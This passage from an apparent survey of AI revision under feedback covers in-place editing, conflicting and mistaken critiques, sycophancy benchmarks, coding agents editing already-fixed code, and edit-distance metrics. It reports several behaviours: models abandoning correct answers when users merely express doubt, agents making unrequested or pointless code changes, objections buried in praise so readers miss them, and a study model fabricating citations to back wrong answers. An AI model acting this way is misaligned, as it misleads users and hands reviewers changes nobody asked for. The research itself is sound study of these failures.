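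Compared with models given only the latest exchange, models given the full conversation were better at preserving correct cells, but Gemma and Llama were worse at correcting errors that the feedback hadn't named. For cells that it had named, the effect varied by model, so the experiment doesn't establish that a long history makes models skip explicit points. The experiment also helps explain why replacing earlier attempts with a summary lowered success in *Seq@K*, since a summary discards sound work along with the mistakes. In-place editing keeps the sound work word for word.

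Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged only 40.6% of a set of GPT-5 mini's edits to maths answers appropriate, and found that another 33.4% applied only part of the feedback. A careful person might edit better. The advantage of in-place editing may be smaller for stronger models. With Gemma 3 27B, it raised the maths score after four rounds only from 91.0% to 92.4%, although the gain on the puzzles was large (48.2% to 65.3% of grids). The researchers couldn't test commercial models, most of which don't let users continue an edited answer.

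Fifteen people who had written research papers also tried the methods on summaries of papers they knew. They rated in-place editing above ordinary feedback on all five questions, with the largest difference in fatigue. They complained that with ordinary feedback the model repeated mistakes and undid edits they had already accepted. But in-place editing helped little when they didn't know how to fix a passage themselves. They rated a mixture of the two highest, and some described restructuring the summary through messages and then polishing it with direct edits.

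### Points that conflict

Suppose the Apollo paragraph gave the weight of the lunar material as 21.5 pounds. A reader complains that the figure is wrong and that there is too little about what the astronauts brought back. Deleting the sentence would remove the wrong figure but make the second problem worse. Changing "pounds" to "kilograms" and adding a phrase about rocks and soil would address both.

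*ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, March 2025) studied this kind of conflict in summaries. It scored each summary for faithfulness (no factual errors), completeness (coverage of the key facts) and conciseness (no unnecessary detail). Deleting a whole sentence to remove a small error makes the summary more faithful but can lose a key fact. Replacing only the wrong phrase avoids the loss.

Two existing methods for correcting factual errors raised faithfulness but lowered completeness. ACUEval moved faithfulness from 78.0 to 80.8 and completeness from 46.4 to 43.8, while DCR moved them to 81.2 and 42.8. Deleted sentences are a likely cause of the drop in completeness, although the scores don't show which sentences were deleted. The drops are small, but completeness was already the lowest of the three scores.

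The researchers also gave a Llama 3.1 8B model different combinations of feedback:

| Feedback given | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original summaries) | 78.0 | 46.4 | 76.4 | 66.9 |
| Faithfulness only | 80.7 | 45.9 | 80.4 | 69.0 |
| Completeness only | 80.4 | 62.0 | 79.0 | 73.8 |
| Conciseness only | 76.7 | 44.2 | 86.3 | 69.1 |
| All three in turn, separate sessions | 78.4 | 51.5 | 84.8 | 71.6 |
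| All three in turn, one conversation | 78.9 | 53.2 | 80.0 | 70.7 |
| All three at once | 80.1 | 56.0 | 83.6 | 73.2 |

Feedback about conciseness alone lowered completeness by 2.2 points, a statistically significant drop. Feedback about faithfulness alone lowered it by 0.5 points, which could be chance. Feedback about completeness alone improved all three scores, so a summary can become more complete without becoming less faithful or concise.

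Yun and colleagues then trained the same small model on 7,700 examples in which a larger model reconsidered its edits when they harmed another aspect of the summary. The trained model scored 82.7 for faithfulness, 60.0 for completeness and 83.4 for conciseness, averaging 75.3. Careful revision can therefore reduce some of these conflicts.

Other conflicts have no solution. If a reader wants the Apollo paragraph cut to 20 words and also wants the launch date, the landing site and each astronaut's role added, no revision is likely to satisfy both requests. The best a model can do is choose one request or a compromise, and tell the reader which it chose. An evaluator who requires every point to be addressed would fail every possible revision, so evaluators need to decide how to treat the conflict before they count the points addressed.

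### One point at a time or all at once

In the ReFeed results, giving all three kinds of feedback at once produced a higher average (73.2) than giving them in turn (71.6 and 70.7). But completeness feedback alone produced 73.8, so adding the other two kinds didn't help the average. Completeness had the most room to improve, and the extra feedback seems to have made the model focus on it less.

Order explains much of the disadvantage of giving feedback in turn. The sequence in the table ended with conciseness, and a model told to shorten a summary may cut facts it has just added. The researchers repeated the comparison with better feedback and different orders. In separate sessions, completeness reached 63.2 when its feedback came last, but only 55.3 when conciseness came last. When the model received all the feedback at once, completeness varied by just 1.5 points across orders. With completeness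 last, separate sessions and all-at-once feedback both averaged about 76.0.

The comparison has limits. The researchers divided the feedback by type, so "one at a time" could still mean several complaints about completeness in one message. They also used a GPT-4o-based evaluator to score the summaries as a whole, and didn't count how many complaints the model had addressed.

Choi and colleagues also ran the ZebraLogic experiments with two corrections per message instead of four. Eight messages with two corrections contain as many corrections as four messages with four, so the table compares the percentage of complete grids after the same maximum number of corrections, using ordinary feedback.

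| Model | Corrections sent, at most | Four per message | Two per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 | 27.1 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 | 24.9 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 22.5 | 38.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8 | 20.4 | 31.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 31.4 | 49.2 |

All five models completed more grids when each message contained two corrections instead of four. This doesn't prove they followed two corrections better than four, because they also had twice as many attempts, and each attempt was another chance to fix errors the messages hadn't named. For the same number of messages, four corrections per message worked better than two. After four messages, Llama 3.1 70B had completed 69.1% of the grids with four corrections per message and 49.2% with two.

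Small batches of corrections may therefore suit a user who finds errors slowly but doesn't mind extra rounds. They are safer for a puzzle than for a summary. Corrections to a puzzle all lead towards the same solution, so a later one gives the model no reason to undo an earlier one. But if a user asks the model to add to a summary and then to shorten it, the model may cut what it just added.

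## Applying a critique that is wrong

The corrections in the logic-puzzle experiments were always right, because a program with access to the solution produced them. Most critiques come from people or models, both of which make mistakes, as the reader of the Apollo paragraph did about Collins.

Models that review code can reject much of the correct work they see. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed pairs of code changes, one correct and one wrong, that the same coding model had written for the same request. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 rejected 41% to 58% of the correct changes. The other seven were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong ones. The coding model had failed at least once on every request, so everyday code may be easier to review. Still, an agent that acted on every rejection by a strict reviewer would often revise code that was already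 correct.

### How a point can be mistaken

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, classified the faults in critiques. Four models commented on answers to a wide range of requests, and GPT-4 put each comment into one of seven categories. Human annotators had devised the categories and scored how severe each fault is.

| Category | Severity |
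|---|---|
| Correct and helpful comment | 0 |
| The criticised passage has no flaw | 5 |
| The description of the flaw is wrong | 4 |
| The suggested fix is unreasonable or introduces an error | 4 |
| The flaw is real but listed under the wrong criterion | 2 |
| The flaw is real but more or less serious than stated | 1 |
| The suggested fix is reasonable but unlikely to help | 1 |

The categories that score 4 or 5 are the ones likely to mislead a reviser. Fixing a flaw helps even if the critique lists it under the wrong criterion.

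The complaint about Collins belongs in the worst category, because sentence 2 has no flaw. A different reader might say, "The year is wrong. It should be 1970." That complaint is right, but the suggested fix would replace one wrong year with another. The best response is to accept the complaint but not the fix, and change 1968 to 1969.

A point in a critique can also be out of date. A critic who marks up an old printout may object to 1968 when the current draft already has 1969. Under the categories, this would be a passage without a flaw, but a reviser can detect it differently, by checking what has changed since the critic read the text.

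Finally, a critic can present a matter of taste as an error. For example, a critic might write "'20 July' is wrong, the correct form is 'July 20'", even though both forms are standard.

Many disputes over a critique depend on what the author intended. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) sorted discussions in which developers replied to comments from AI code reviewers. Developers defended the code as a deliberate design decision in 112 discussions, called the comment incorrect in 67, and accepted the feedback in 114. One of the comments called incorrect warned that a change had removed setup steps the build needed, but according to the developer those steps had never existed. A developer's rejection doesn't prove that the comment was wrong. But a model that revises someone else's code may be unable to tell whether an odd-looking line is deliberate, in which case it has to ask.

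Because GPT-4's sorting could be wrong, Lan and colleagues also judged critiques by the revisions they led to. When one critique seemed better than another, four small models revised the answer using each, and the pair stayed in the dataset only if the critique that seemed better led to higher-scoring revisions. This works as long as the models follow the critiques, since a model that ignored bad advice would make a bad critique look harmless.

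### False facts and unwelcome preferences

Suppose a draft says the lunar material weighed 21.5 kilograms, and the user writes, "The lunar material weighed 21.5 pounds." That is false, so the model should keep the kilograms. If the user instead writes, "Give the weight in pounds," the model should change it to about 47.4 pounds, even if kilograms suit the paragraph better. Users are entitled to decide how their own text should look without justifying it.

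The complaint about "20 July" combines a false claim with a legitimate request. A good revision would use "July 20", and the note could mention that both forms are correct. If the complaint came from the user, an evaluator should count it as a valid point even though the reason given is wrong. If it came from a reviewing model in an automated process, the reviser should defer to it less and can check whether the change would serve the user's original request.

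If the user would rather have all three astronauts on the surface, the model should write that in a short story but not in a factual paragraph, because a preference doesn't make a false statement true.

### The case for sometimes refusing

The argument that a good reviser must sometimes decline a point has four premises:

1. Some critiques contain mistaken points.
2. Applying a mistaken point makes the output worse, or changes it for no reason.
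3. The aim of a revision is to give the user a better output, which can differ from doing what every comment says.
4. A model can sometimes recognise a mistaken point.

If all four are true, then a model that applies every point will sometimes do damage it could have avoided.

The code-review results make the first premise hard to dispute, and the second follows from the definition of a mistaken critique. The third has exceptions, such as the "edit-only" prompt described earlier, or a user who insists on the change after hearing the model's objection.

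Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. A model can check the claim about Collins against its own knowledge or NASA's website, but it can't check a comment such as "my grandfather was in the control room and it was much quieter than that", and it has no good grounds to refuse to apply it.

The main objection to encouraging models to reject wrong critiques is that they will resist valid ones too. A critique can conflict with a model's belief because either the critique or the belief is wrong, and the conflict alone doesn't show which. Models already fail to apply some correct feedback, and encouraging them to refuse could make this worse. A model can still be right to reject a critique, but a low rate of applying wrong critiques is a good result only if the model also applies valid ones.

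### Two acceptance rates

To test for this, an evaluator needs two numbers:

Valid acceptance = valid points applied / all valid points

Invalid acceptance = invalid points applied / all invalid points

If 20 of 100 critique points are invalid, a model that accepts 90% of the valid points and 40% of the invalid ones makes 72 sound changes and 8 harmful ones. A model that accepts every point makes 80 sound changes and 20 harmful ones.

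The first model applied 80 of the 100 points. A perfect reviser would also apply 80, the valid ones, so a single compliance rate would give both the same score.

By being selective, the first model gave up 8 sound changes and avoided 12 harmful ones. That is worthwhile if a harmful change does more than two-thirds as much harm as a sound change does good. If only 5 of the 100 points were invalid, a model with the same acceptance rates would give up 9.5 sound changes to avoid 3 harmful ones, and a harmful change would have to do more than three times as much harm as a sound one does good. Refusing points is therefore most useful when the critic is unreliable or when a false change would do a lot of harm, as it might in a medical leaflet.

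### When a user proposes the wrong answer

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, measured both rates for ten models. Each model answered four-option multiple-choice questions from an existing set, SycoBench-600. If the model was right, a follow-up message proposed a particular wrong option, and if it was wrong, the message proposed the correct one. Each message had three wordings. For seven of the models, the researchers reanalysed published logs covering 555 of the 600 questions. They ran the three smallest models themselves.

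The last column of the table applies each model's rates to the example of 80 valid and 20 invalid points.

| Model | Left a correct answer after a wrong suggestion | Adopted the correct answer after a right suggestion | Sound / harmful changes per 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% | 64 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.4% | 82.2% | 66 / 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.7% | 59.0% | 47 / 1 |
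| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% | 80 / 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.9% | 43.4% | 35 / 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.9% | 31.6% | 25 / 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.2% | 75.6% | 60 / 12 |
| Qwen3 4B | 24.9% | 70.5% | 56 / 5 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 100% | 100% | 80 / 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 35.8% | 29 / 10 |

SmolLM3 accepted every correction, right or wrong. It would have scored perfectly on a benchmark with only valid feedback. Gemma 3 4B did worse in one respect, since it was more likely to abandon a correct answer than to accept a valid correction.

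Nee and colleagues calculate a model's "selectivity" by subtracting the rate at which it applies invalid criticisms from the rate at which it applies valid ones. GPT-4o ranks first with 71.6 points, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gets 52.2. But subtraction gives both rates equal weight, which suits a critic who is wrong half the time. If 20 of 100 criticisms were invalid, Haiku would make about 16 more sound changes than GPT-4o and 8 more harmful ones. Haiku would be the better reviser unless a harmful change did about twice as much damage as a sound one did good.

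These are single-letter answers, mostly from 2024 and 2025 models, so the last column only illustrates the arithmetic. Some rates also rest on little data. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong in fewer than 5% of its 1,665 trials, which left about 78 in which it could accept a correct suggestion.

### Doubt, authority and evidence

As the table shows, GPT-4o mini rarely abandoned a correct answer when the challenge suggested a specific wrong option. Nee and colleagues also challenged correct answers by expressing doubt and by claiming that an expert disagreed. GPT-4o mini initially answered 79.1% of the questions correctly, but stayed correct under all three kinds of challenge in only 29.8% of trials. Since the wrong suggestion so rarely changed its answer, the expressed doubt or the claimed expert disagreement must account for nearly all of the loss. A critic who writes "are you sure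 about this?" could therefore lead this model to abandon more correct answers than one who names a false answer.

Newer models also respond differently to different challenges. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) replayed scripted challenges about 760,000 times across eleven frontier models and compared each result with a run without the challenge. A model's rank when the user asserted the opposite answer predicted almost nothing about its rank when the user only questioned the answer. One model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any reasoning.

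Telling a model only that its answer is wrong gives it very little information but can cause many changes. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a chemistry model was told its answer was wrong whether or not it was. It abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. Some answers would have changed in a fresh attempt, but accuracy also fell, by 3.2 to 3.7 points at the first stage of training and by 8.7 to 9.2 points at the third. The damage was greatest after preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses.

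Telling a model that it made an error may matter more than the criticism that follows. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) tested critiques of a model's reasoning with and without a statement that its earlier evaluation was incorrect. Without the statement, neither GPT-4 Turbo nor GPT-5.2 gave up any correct answers. The test used only 20 correct answers per model, so it could have found no cases even if the models give up one correct answer in ten.

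A model can accept a false correction even when it is also given evidence against it. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) followed initially correct answers with a false correction and verified evidence against that correction. Only 22 of the 115 responses were correct, compared with 108 of 115 when the original question was repeated without a correction.

Results were much better in *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), where models corrected their work after the experimenters had restored the original source. A false complaint about a sound part of the work, much like the complaint about Collins, never made either of the two models abandon the true value in 24 trials each. The experimenters then tried four rounds of insistence and a fabricated source. Frontier models kept the true value in 90% to 100% of trials, but a model with 8 billion parameters did so in at most 27%. The two studies used different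 tasks, so comparing them doesn't show what form the evidence should take, but model size clearly mattered in the second.

False corrections can come with convincing support too. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a model fabricated a justification, a citation and an abstract to support a wrong answer when the tested model had been right, and the right answer when it had been wrong. The quality of the support therefore gave no clue to which corrections were valid, so the tested model had to judge the claim itself.

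### Training a model to hold its ground

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) directly tested the main objection to refusing critiques. They used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model had answered correctly, the user proposed a wrong answer and asked if the model was sure. When a model had answered incorrectly, it received a reference note with evidence for the correct answer.

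Before any extra training, three of the models gave up between 49.9% and 73.6% of their correct answers, averaged over four sets of questions. The fourth, Qwen3 8B, gave up 17.1%. With the reference note, the models corrected between 53.7% and 64.1% of their wrong answers. They corrected fewer when the same information appeared as the user's own opinion.

The researchers then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B became 32.9 percentage points less likely to abandon a correct answer. It also became less likely to accept evidence that it was wrong, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and 48.9 points when it came from the user.

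On questions about obscure people and things, however, the same training made Llama 3.1 both firmer (by 41.9 points) and more willing to accept evidence (by 9.6 and 11.3 points). Training on examples of both behaviours worked better. It improved both behaviours on three of the four sets of questions for Llama 3.1, but on only one for Qwen3, which had been the firmest to begin with.

Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may be why training on one often affects the other. They tried to separate the two by adjusting the models' internal activity directly, but the gains were modest and depended on the model. Only the valid corrections in their test came with evidence, which is a weakness because a model could do well just by checking whether evidence was present. Adding fabricated citations to the false corrections would expose a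 model that had learned to do this.

### FB-Bench: correcting errors and keeping right answers

*FB-Bench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, scored both abilities on a wider range of tasks. Its 591 conversations in Chinese cover eight kinds of task, including coding, translation and writing. Each has a request, a ready-made answer and a user's feedback, and the tested model writes the next reply. The answer is faulty in the error-correction conversations and good in the response-maintenance ones, where the user may question it, offer misinformation, claim false credentials or make an unreasonable demand.

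In the published results, the 27 models' scores for correcting errors and for keeping right answers correlate at about 0.49. Models that were good at one tended to be good at the other, but with large exceptions. InternLM3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had nearly the same score for correcting errors (50.85 and 51.17), but InternLM3 had the best score of all for keeping right answers (81.04) and Llama 3.1 had the worst (38.21). DeepSeek-V3 came first overall, with 74.24 for correcting errors and 75.48 for keeping right answers.

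The four best models all scored above 80 for correcting errors when the user gave a hint, but even they did poorly when users offered misinformation or false credentials.

The two scores use different scales, and neither is an acceptance rate. Error correction allows partial credit. In one example, the model has to work out how long a monkey takes to climb a 20-metre tree if it climbs 3 metres a minute and slides back 2. The answer is 18 minutes, but a reply of 19 minutes and 20 seconds earned half marks for correct intermediate steps. Response maintenance is all or nothing, so equal scores don't mean that a model is equally good at both.

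In another example, the model passes the maintenance test but can still mislead the user. The user wrongly suggests that D came first in a race, when the clues put D second. The model thanks the user, says its earlier answer was wrong, works through the clues again and arrives at the same ranking. The judge gives it full marks. The answer is correct, but a user who read only the opening would think the model had conceded.

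### FixedBench: bug reports about fixed bugs

FixedBench, introduced in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), tests how coding agents handle critiques that are out of date. It uses 200 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding tasks, and applies the correct fix before the agent starts. The agent then receives the report as if the bug were still there. It can add tests, comments or documentation, but any other change to the code counts as a failure. The situation is realistic, since a 2013 study cited in the paper found that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of a project's bug reports.

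Across five models, agents made undesirable changes in 35% to 65% of cases, even though they had a working environment and a project history whose latest entry was the fix. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) similarly found that agents usually edited the code when asked to review a change with no defect.

The researchers tried four instructions on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. They also tested the opposite case, in which the code contained a failed fix by a weaker model and still needed work. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent left the code alone.

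| Code and instruction | Right response | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already fixed; bug report only | Leave alone | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| Already fixed; edit the code | Leave alone | 56.5 | 36.5 |
| Already fixed; reproduce the bug, then fix it | Leave alone | 65.5 | 47.5 |
| Already fixed; reproduce the bug, then fix it or make no changes | Leave alone | 80.5 | 88.5 |
| Failed fix; bug report only | Edit | 70.7 | 77.3 |
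| Failed fix; reproduce the bug, then fix it or make no changes | Edit | 81.3 | 93.6 |

Telling agents to reproduce the bug first, with no other instruction, made no difference to Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Results improved when the agents were also told to make no changes if the bug was gone.

Records of Sonnet's work suggest that the wording of the instruction led it to change code even when it had recognised that the bug was already fixed. Sonnet recognised this in 79.5% of cases with the plain instruction to reproduce and fix, and in 81.0% with the option to make no changes, but with that option it left the code alone 15 percentage points more often. The plain instruction ended with an order to fix the issue, so an agent that found nothing wrong could follow it only by changing something. A model labelled these records and agreed only moderately well with people, but the gap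 between how often Sonnet recognised that the bug was fixed and how often it left the code alone is too large to dismiss.

More reasoning hardly helped. GPT-5.4 mini left the fixed code unchanged in 61.5% of cases at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error.

On 150 tasks with a failed fix, the option to make no changes increased how often both agents left broken code alone, by 10.6 percentage points for Sonnet and 16.3 for GPT-5.4 mini. The share of these tasks solved fell from 8.7% to 6.0% for Sonnet and from 5.3% to 2.9% for GPT-5.4 mini, but these drops are small enough to be chance. The option didn't reduce success on ordinary bugs that nobody had tried to fix.

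Most of this passivity existed before the new instruction, however. Given only the bug report, both agents edited the code more often when the report was out of date than when it was still valid (35.0% vs. 29.3% of cases for Sonnet, and 39.5% vs. 22.7% for GPT-5.4 mini). The comparison isn't quite fair, because the tasks with failed fixes were probably harder and the code may have looked repaired. But it suggests that the agents often couldn't tell a working fix from a broken one, and an instruction about when to stop can't give them that ability.

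In FixedBench, the undesirable changes that count as invalid acceptance include pointless edits as well as damaging ones. In nearly half of the runs in which Sonnet edited code that was already fixed, it made at least one edit that had no real effect on the program's behaviour.

### Objections that readers miss

When a model declines a point, it has to say so in its note and explain why. Otherwise the reader may think the model overlooked the comment, or may go on believing that Collins walked on the Moon. The model could write "I left sentence 2 as it was, because Collins stayed in orbit", whereas "Collins's role is an interesting part of the story, and accounts of it vary" would leave the reader unsure whether the model had rejected the comment.

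*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models often write more like the second example. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received requests that contained a false statement, either from a student who wanted search terms for an exam topic or from a professor who wanted academic papers. The requests were in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. None of the users was criticising an earlier answer, so the study is only indirect evidence about how models reject a point in a critique.

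The models objected to the false statement in 65.3% of their responses. When they objected, they typically said explicitly that the claim was wrong less than half the time. Otherwise they used softer language, such as saying the claim was increasingly seen as "an oversimplification". In 29.4% of all responses, the model mixed its objection with praise or agreement, often putting the agreement first. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1% of its responses. Models also objected less when the user attributed the claim to a textbook rather than a friend.

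To test how such responses affect readers, the researchers asked 300 speakers of English, German or Chinese to rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's response. After an indirect objection, English speakers rated the statement as inaccurate 28.7% of the time and German speakers 28.6%. After an explicit objection, they did so 46.7% and 43.8% of the time. Among Chinese speakers, only responses that combined agreement with an indirect objection changed the ratings significantly.

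Directness therefore seems to help English and German readers, but participants still missed the error in more than half of the ratings after an explicit correction. The responses averaged nearly 47 lines, only two or three of which contained the objection, and the participants were busy picking out search terms. Some may have noticed the objection and not believed it. A short note about a declined point would be easier to find, though the study did not test one.

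Starting each response with "Wait a minute" made models object more often, but some of them then objected to true statements as well.

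## Measuring change that nobody requested

In FixedBench, agents were supposed to leave the code alone, so almost any edit to it counted as a failure. But most critiques call for a change, so an evaluator has to separate the changes the critique made necessary from those nobody requested.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much unrequested change it contains. A request for the Apollo paragraph in French requires changing nearly every word, while correcting the wrong year takes one digit and one word. Size doesn't indicate harm either, as the one-word change from kilograms to pounds showed.

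Better measures need more than the original and the revision. Some need the smallest correct fix, and others need a label for every sentence or object. The more information a measure needs, the fewer revisions an evaluator can use it on.

### With only the two versions

The word-level edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. The smallest fix for the Apollo paragraph changes 1968 to 1969, "EVA" to "moonwalk" and "seven" to "eight", so its distance from the original is 3.

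*Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (Martin and Van Durme, 2026) divides this distance by the length of the original to get a word edit rate. It also reports preservation, the share of the original that the revision leaves unchanged. The three-word Apollo fix has an edit rate of about 6% and preserves about 94%.

They used these measures to compare ways of adding information to a document. In one experiment, a model revised English Wikipedia articles with facts from other language editions. In the other, it updated reports when new sources appeared. These revisions responded to new material rather than a critique, but the measures work the same way. Their own method, "filtered facts", extracts separate facts from the sources and drops those already in the document before rewriting starts.

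| Document and method | Edits per 100 original words | Original preserved | Separate blocks of changes | Length relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, filtered facts | 131 | 97.3% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| Wikipedia, unfiltered facts | 92 | 94.6% | 25.3 | 1.8 |
| Wikipedia, raw source text | 138 | 96.9% | 14.7 | 2.3 |
| Reports, filtered facts | 372 | 96.3% | 20.5 | 4.7 |
| Reports, raw source text | 330 | 98.2% | 12.5 | 4.3 |
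| Reports, written again from scratch | 130 | 37.3% | 56.1 | 1.2 |

The edit rate can exceed 100 because every inserted word counts. The first and last rows have almost the same edit rate, but one method kept nearly the whole article and the other kept little more than a third of the report. Starting from scratch had the lowest edit rate of the three ways of updating reports because it produced much shorter texts.

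Neither figure is better just because it is higher or lower. A high edit rate is appropriate when the user wants a lot of new material, and a text returned unchanged has perfect preservation even if none of the critique was applied.

A reviewer has to approve each separate block of changes, so the number of blocks is a rough measure of the reviewer's work. On Wikipedia, the method with unfiltered facts made the smallest change overall but produced more than twice as many blocks as the method with filtered ones. Without the filter, the model also received facts that the article already contained, and it revised passages that didn't need to change.

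Edit distance also exaggerates some harmless changes. Moving sentence 5 of the Apollo paragraph to follow sentence 1 keeps every word, but can count as up to 18 edits because each of the sentence's nine words may be counted as both a deletion and an insertion.

The more serious gap is that preservation can barely fall when a revision changes the meaning. If the Apollo fix also turns kilograms into pounds, preservation drops only from 94% to 92%. To check meaning, an evaluator has to compare what the texts state. Martin and Van Durme did this by splitting the original articles into separate facts and measuring what share of them the rewrites retained. The share was about 95% for all three Wikipedia methods.

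They also had seven models answer questions about the original English content. Average accuracy was 92.0% with the original article and about 88% with each of the rewrites. That suggests the rewrites lost some content, but they were also about twice as long, so the models may have had more trouble finding answers that were still there.

### With a known minimal fix

*When Models Edit Too Much* gets around the lack of a known fix by starting with code that works. The researchers took 400 short Python functions and planted one or two small errors in each, such as a "less than" that should be "less than or equal to". They kept a function only if the error made it fail its tests. The minimal fix is then to reverse the planted errors, and the excess edit distance is the amount by which a model's change exceeds it:

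E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

C is the corrupted code, G is the code with the minimal fix, and M is the model's version. The distance d is the number of token changes between two versions, divided by the length of the longer one. Tokens here are names, operators and punctuation marks, but not comments or layout. Counting tokens instead of characters prevents a long variable name from counting more than a short one.

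The same formula works on the words of the Apollo paragraph. The minimal fix changes three of 49 words, so d(G, C) is 3/49, or 0.06. Each of these revisions addresses both valid points and makes the follow-on change:

| Revision | Words changed | Length of longer version | d(M, C) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal fix | 3 | 49 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Minimal fix, but "kilograms" becomes "pounds" | 4 | 49 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
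| "EVA" becomes "extravehicular activity (EVA), or time outside the spacecraft," | 9 | 56 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Minimal fix plus "The crew had left Cape Kennedy four days earlier aboard a Saturn V rocket." | 17 | 63 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Apart from the minimal fix, the revision with the lowest excess is the only one that introduces a new error. The revision that adds a true but unrequested sentence about the launch scores about ten times as high. The longer explanation of EVA addresses the point well, and is arguably more helpful than "moonwalk", but it scores about five times as high as the revision with the error.

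Returning the corrupted code unchanged would give the lowest possible excess, slightly below zero, so the researchers calculate the excess only for repairs that pass the tests. But this average can make a weak model look better than it is, because it covers only the few problems the model solved.

Subtracting the minimal fix makes little difference in this benchmark, because half of the fixes change a single token and the average fix has a distance of only 0.017. The subtraction would matter more where required changes vary in size. For example, renaming a function that a program calls 40 times requires many edits.

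Reversing a planted error isn't always the smallest repair that passes the tests. When the researchers trained models to make smaller edits and tested them on new kinds of errors, 8.5% of the correct repairs changed fewer tokens than the reference fix. One possible reason is that a function with several planted errors can pass its tests even if one error remains.

The researchers also tried a version of the measure based on CodeBLEU, a common score for the similarity of two programs. In two cases, o4-mini fixed the error and renamed nearby variables, while GPT-4.1 rewrote whole statements. Token distance was lower for o4-mini's smaller changes, but CodeBLEU gave GPT-4.1 the better score because its rewrites left longer stretches of the old code intact. A general similarity score can therefore be better for the larger rewrite.

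#### Added complexity

A short change can still make code harder to follow, so the researchers also measure added cognitive complexity. Cognitive complexity is a score that rises with each branch or loop, and further when one is inside another. The researchers subtract the score of the minimally fixed code from that of the model's version. Suppose a model corrects a comparison inside a loop and also adds a check to skip missing values. The check takes only a few tokens but adds two points, one for the new branch and one for its position inside the loop.

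This measure covers only structure, so it misses other unrequested changes. For example, a model could rename every variable in the function without raising the score.

#### The check against developers

The researchers showed three developers 100 pairs of repairs to find out whether the two measures match human judgment. Both repairs in a pair fixed the same function and passed its tests. The developers didn't know which models had written the repairs, and they chose which one was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original.

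| Question | Excess distance matched the majority | Added complexity matched the majority | Two developers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is easier to review? | 94.8% | 72.7% | 84.0% |
| Which is more faithful? | 96.9% | 69.2% | 92.3% |

Excess distance did very well, but the first two columns exclude pairs on which the developers reached no majority or called a tie, and those were probably the hardest pairs. The complexity column also excludes pairs with equal scores.

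The result supports using excess distance to rank repairs by how much review they need. It doesn't show that the extra changes were bad, since a developer can find a repair harder to review and still prefer it.

In a separate audit, one annotator examined 100 passing repairs with high excess scores and found unnecessary edits in 79. Another 17 were valid alternative fixes, and four were unclear. Excluding the unclear cases, 82.3% had unnecessary edits (95% interval 73.5% to 88.6%). A high average score is therefore good evidence that a model changes too much, but a high score on a single repair is not good evidence that the repair has unnecessary edits, because about one in six of the clear cases was a valid alternative fix.

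Low scores also need caution, because it appears that a repair can pass its tests, change little text and still behave differently from the original. GPT-5.5 labelled 8,195 passing repairs by the kind of unrequested change they contained. Among those with an excess above zero but no higher than 0.1, it labelled 17.9% as changing the function's outputs, its side effects or the way it modifies data. Five models agreed only moderately on this label (a kappa of 0.40), so the exact share is uncertain.

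### With a label for every sentence

None of these measures can detect when a model fails to make a required follow-on change. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) measures such omissions directly. The benchmark consists of artificial research papers, each paired with an instruction to change one fact. One instruction changes the number of documents in a dataset from 215 to 80. Because a program generated each paper from a list of facts, it could record which sentences depend on which fact.

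Every sentence has one of three labels. Direct targets state the edited fact, required updates depend on it and have to change too, and protected sentences have nothing to do with it. Each label has its own rate:

- Local Edit Success is the share of direct targets that the revision updates correctly.
- Edit-Ripple Adherence is the share of required updates that it makes correctly.
- Collateral Damage Rate is the share of protected sentences that it damages.

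Consider this revision of the Apollo paragraph:

> Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. Armstrong and Aldrin walked on the surface while Collins stayed in orbit. Their moonwalk lasted about two and a half hours. They brought back about 21.5 pounds of lunar material. The landing came seven years after Kennedy's 1961 speech.

Sentences 1 and 3 are the direct targets, and both are right. Sentence 5 is the only required update, and the model missed it. Of the two protected sentences, the model left sentence 2 unchanged and damaged sentence 4.

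| Rate | Result |
|---|---|
| Local Edit Success | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Edit-Ripple Adherence | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| Collateral Damage Rate | 1 of 2 (50%) |

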